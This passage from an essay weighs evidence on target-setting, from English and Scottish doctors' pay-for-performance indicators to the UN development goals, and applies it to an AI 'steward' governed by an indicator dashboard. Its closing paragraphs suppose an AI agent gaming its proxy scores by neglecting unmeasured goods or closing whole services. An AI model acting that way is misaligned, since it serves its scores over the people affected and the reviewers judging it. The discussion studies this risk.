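The scheme still runs in England, but the health service has dropped many of its indicators, and Scotland abolished it in 2016. *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin, Roland and colleagues, 2018) examined 12 indicators for which doctors in England were no longer paid from 2014. Recorded performance on all 12 fell within a year, while performance on six indicators that still earned payments barely changed. Recorded lifestyle advice to patients with high blood pressure fell by 62 percentage points, though doctors may still have been giving advice without recording it. Thyroid testing of patients with an underactive thyroid fell by 12 percentage points, and since those results enter the record automatically, doctors had probably ordered fewer tests.

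Matias, Jacobs and Aragón (2024), in *Assessing the uptake of incentivised physical health checks*, found that uptake of weight, cholesterol and alcohol checks among people with serious mental illness changed immediately both when the payments ended and when they returned.

Scotland abandoned its list of indicators partly to free doctors' time for patients, so the change could have shown whether unlisted care recovers. In *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives*, Morales, Minchin and colleagues (2023) compared Scotland with England on 16 indicators the two countries had shared. Three years after the change, Scotland was significantly behind on ten. It was 40 percentage points behind on recording care plans for mental illness, but not significantly behind on flu vaccination or heart drugs, which are harder to misrecord. The researchers concluded that the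 quality of care itself probably fell only slightly. They had no data on care that the scheme had never paid for, so nobody knows whether the freed time went to something patients valued more.

Removing a payment may also leave performance on an activity worse than before the payment began. Ho and colleagues had data on both the introduction and the removal of payments for 14 sets of indicators. Performance was typically 1.4 points above trend three years after payments began and 3.9 points below trend three years after they ended. The two figures come from different periods and partly reflect changes in record-keeping, but Ho and colleagues suggest that the payments may have weakened doctors' own motivation to maintain quality.

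If scoring people on a task makes them less willing to do it once the scoring stops, that complicates the plan of giving a steward new targets at each review. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot responds only to its current proxy, so it has no goodwill to lose. An agent with some goodwill might look after town councils until people add them to its targets, and then neglect them once people replace those targets with others.

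### From eight development goals to seventeen

The United Nations set eight Millennium Development Goals for the years up to 2015, including reducing extreme poverty and deaths of children and mothers. The goals had about 20 targets and 60 indicators. In the Power of Numbers project, scholars traced how 11 of the goals and targets affected policy and thinking about development.

In *The Power of Numbers*, Fukuda-Parr, Yamin and Greenstein (2014) report that the goals drew support and money to global priorities, but that many indicators were poorly chosen and distorted priorities. They call target-setting a valuable but blunt tool. They recommend choosing indicators based partly on how well they respond to policy and whether the data exist.

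For example, in *MDG Strengths as Weaknesses*, an article for the policy centre ECDPM, Fukuda-Parr argues that the goals turned sexual and reproductive health into a medical objective. This decided where funding went and displaced concerns about choice, dignity and the social changes that women's health depends on, all of which are hard to count. A clinic can deliver babies safely while giving women little say over whether or when to have them, and a count of maternal deaths would not reflect that lack of choice.

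This evidence is weaker than the evidence on doctors. The case studies trace what governments and donors did after adopting the goals, but they have no comparison group, and nobody measured dignity before and after. Fukuda-Parr and Yamin (2015) did find that targets could change how people understood development problems, an effect missing from the models, where true value stays the same whatever people choose to measure. Reviewers who have judged a steward by four indicators for twenty years might similarly come to think those four are most of what matters, and stop looking for what is missing.

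The Sustainable Development Goals, the source of many indicators in the beyond-GDP dashboard, replaced the Millennium Development Goals in 2015. The 17 goals have 169 targets and more than 200 indicators, and they cover cities, oceans, inequality and justice as well as health and poverty.

The longer list seems to have changed policy very little. *Scientific evidence on the political impact of the Sustainable Development Goals* (Biermann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 3,000 studies published between 2016 and April 2021 and found that the goals had mainly affected how people talk about sustainable development. New laws and changes in government spending were rare. The goals are not legally binding, and policymakers could interpret them to suit their own purposes or pursue only the ones they liked.

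Results on the indicators are also poor. Of the 139 targets for which a trend could be established in the 2026 progress report, 36% are on track or making moderate progress, 49% are moving too slowly and 15% are worse than in 2015, according to the United Nations' *With fewer than five years to 2030, a decisive final push*. In a separate report, the UN Sustainable Development Solutions Network projects that only 16% of targets will be met by 2030, according to the Daily Tribune's *Despite geopolitical headwinds and slow progress, global commitment to SDGs holds strong* (2026).

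The goals may still have had some influence despite these figures, because wars, debt and falling aid would have slowed progress anyway. The long list of indicators is useful even though nobody optimizes it. Data existed for only half the indicators a decade ago and now exist for nearly all of them, so people can see that 15% of the targets have gone backwards, including any that governments would rather not discuss.

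### Coverage and force

Together, these programmes suggest that the more of what people value a list includes, the less it changes their behaviour. A long list may displace less of what it omits simply because it has less influence. If so, the Sustainable Development Goals would be a poor model for a dashboard meant to control a steward.

The doctors' list was also long, yet it changed their behavior within a year because a quarter of their income depended on it, so length can't be the whole explanation. The first set of development goals was aimed mainly at poorer countries, where donors decided how to spend a lot of the money. The second set applies to every country, and most governments don't depend on donors. Money may therefore explain the first set's influence better than its small number of indicators does.

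But a longer list does weaken the incentive on each indicator when a fixed reward has to cover them all. In the earlier square-root example, people valued 100 things equally, and an agent gave equal weight to the score and to people's values. Suppose the rewards for all the indicators always have a total weight of 10, split equally. The table compares the effort each thing gets with its ideal effort.

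| Indicators | Effort on each measured thing | Effort on each unmeasured thing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times the ideal | 45% of the ideal |
| 4 | 8.4 times | 69% |
| 10 | 3.1 times | 77% |
| 50 | 1.2 times | 82% |

An agent rewarded on one indicator puts over half its effort into it, whereas a reward based on fifty hardly changes what the agent would have done anyway, so it takes less effort away from unmeasured things. Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for weak incentives follows the same logic, and here adding indicators weakens the incentives.

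Supporters of broad dashboards can point out that doctors had a lot of money at stake and a list that covered only part of medicine, yet care outside the list fell at most a few points behind its trend on average. Critics can reply that neglect still occurred under 146 indicators chosen partly to prevent it, and that care tended to decline when it was removed from the list. They can add that the longest list displaced little only because governments mostly ignored it.

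The critics' case is stronger for an AI steward, because several things that held the doctors back might not apply to it. Doctors had professional guidelines, training and patients in front of them, which gave them reasons to provide care they weren't paid for. They could trade one kind of care for another mainly by deciding how to spend a short appointment, while a steward could close a whole service and move its staff elsewhere. It could also keep finding such trades long after a doctor would have run out of ideas.

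Spreading the reward more thinly also stops working if the agent has almost no other motives. If the agent in the table gave 99% of its weight to the score instead of half, then with fifty indicators each unmeasured thing would get about 0.5% of its ideal effort instead of 82%. An agent that cared only about the score would behave the same whether the total reward was 10 or 10 million, because only the proportions between the indicators would matter to it.
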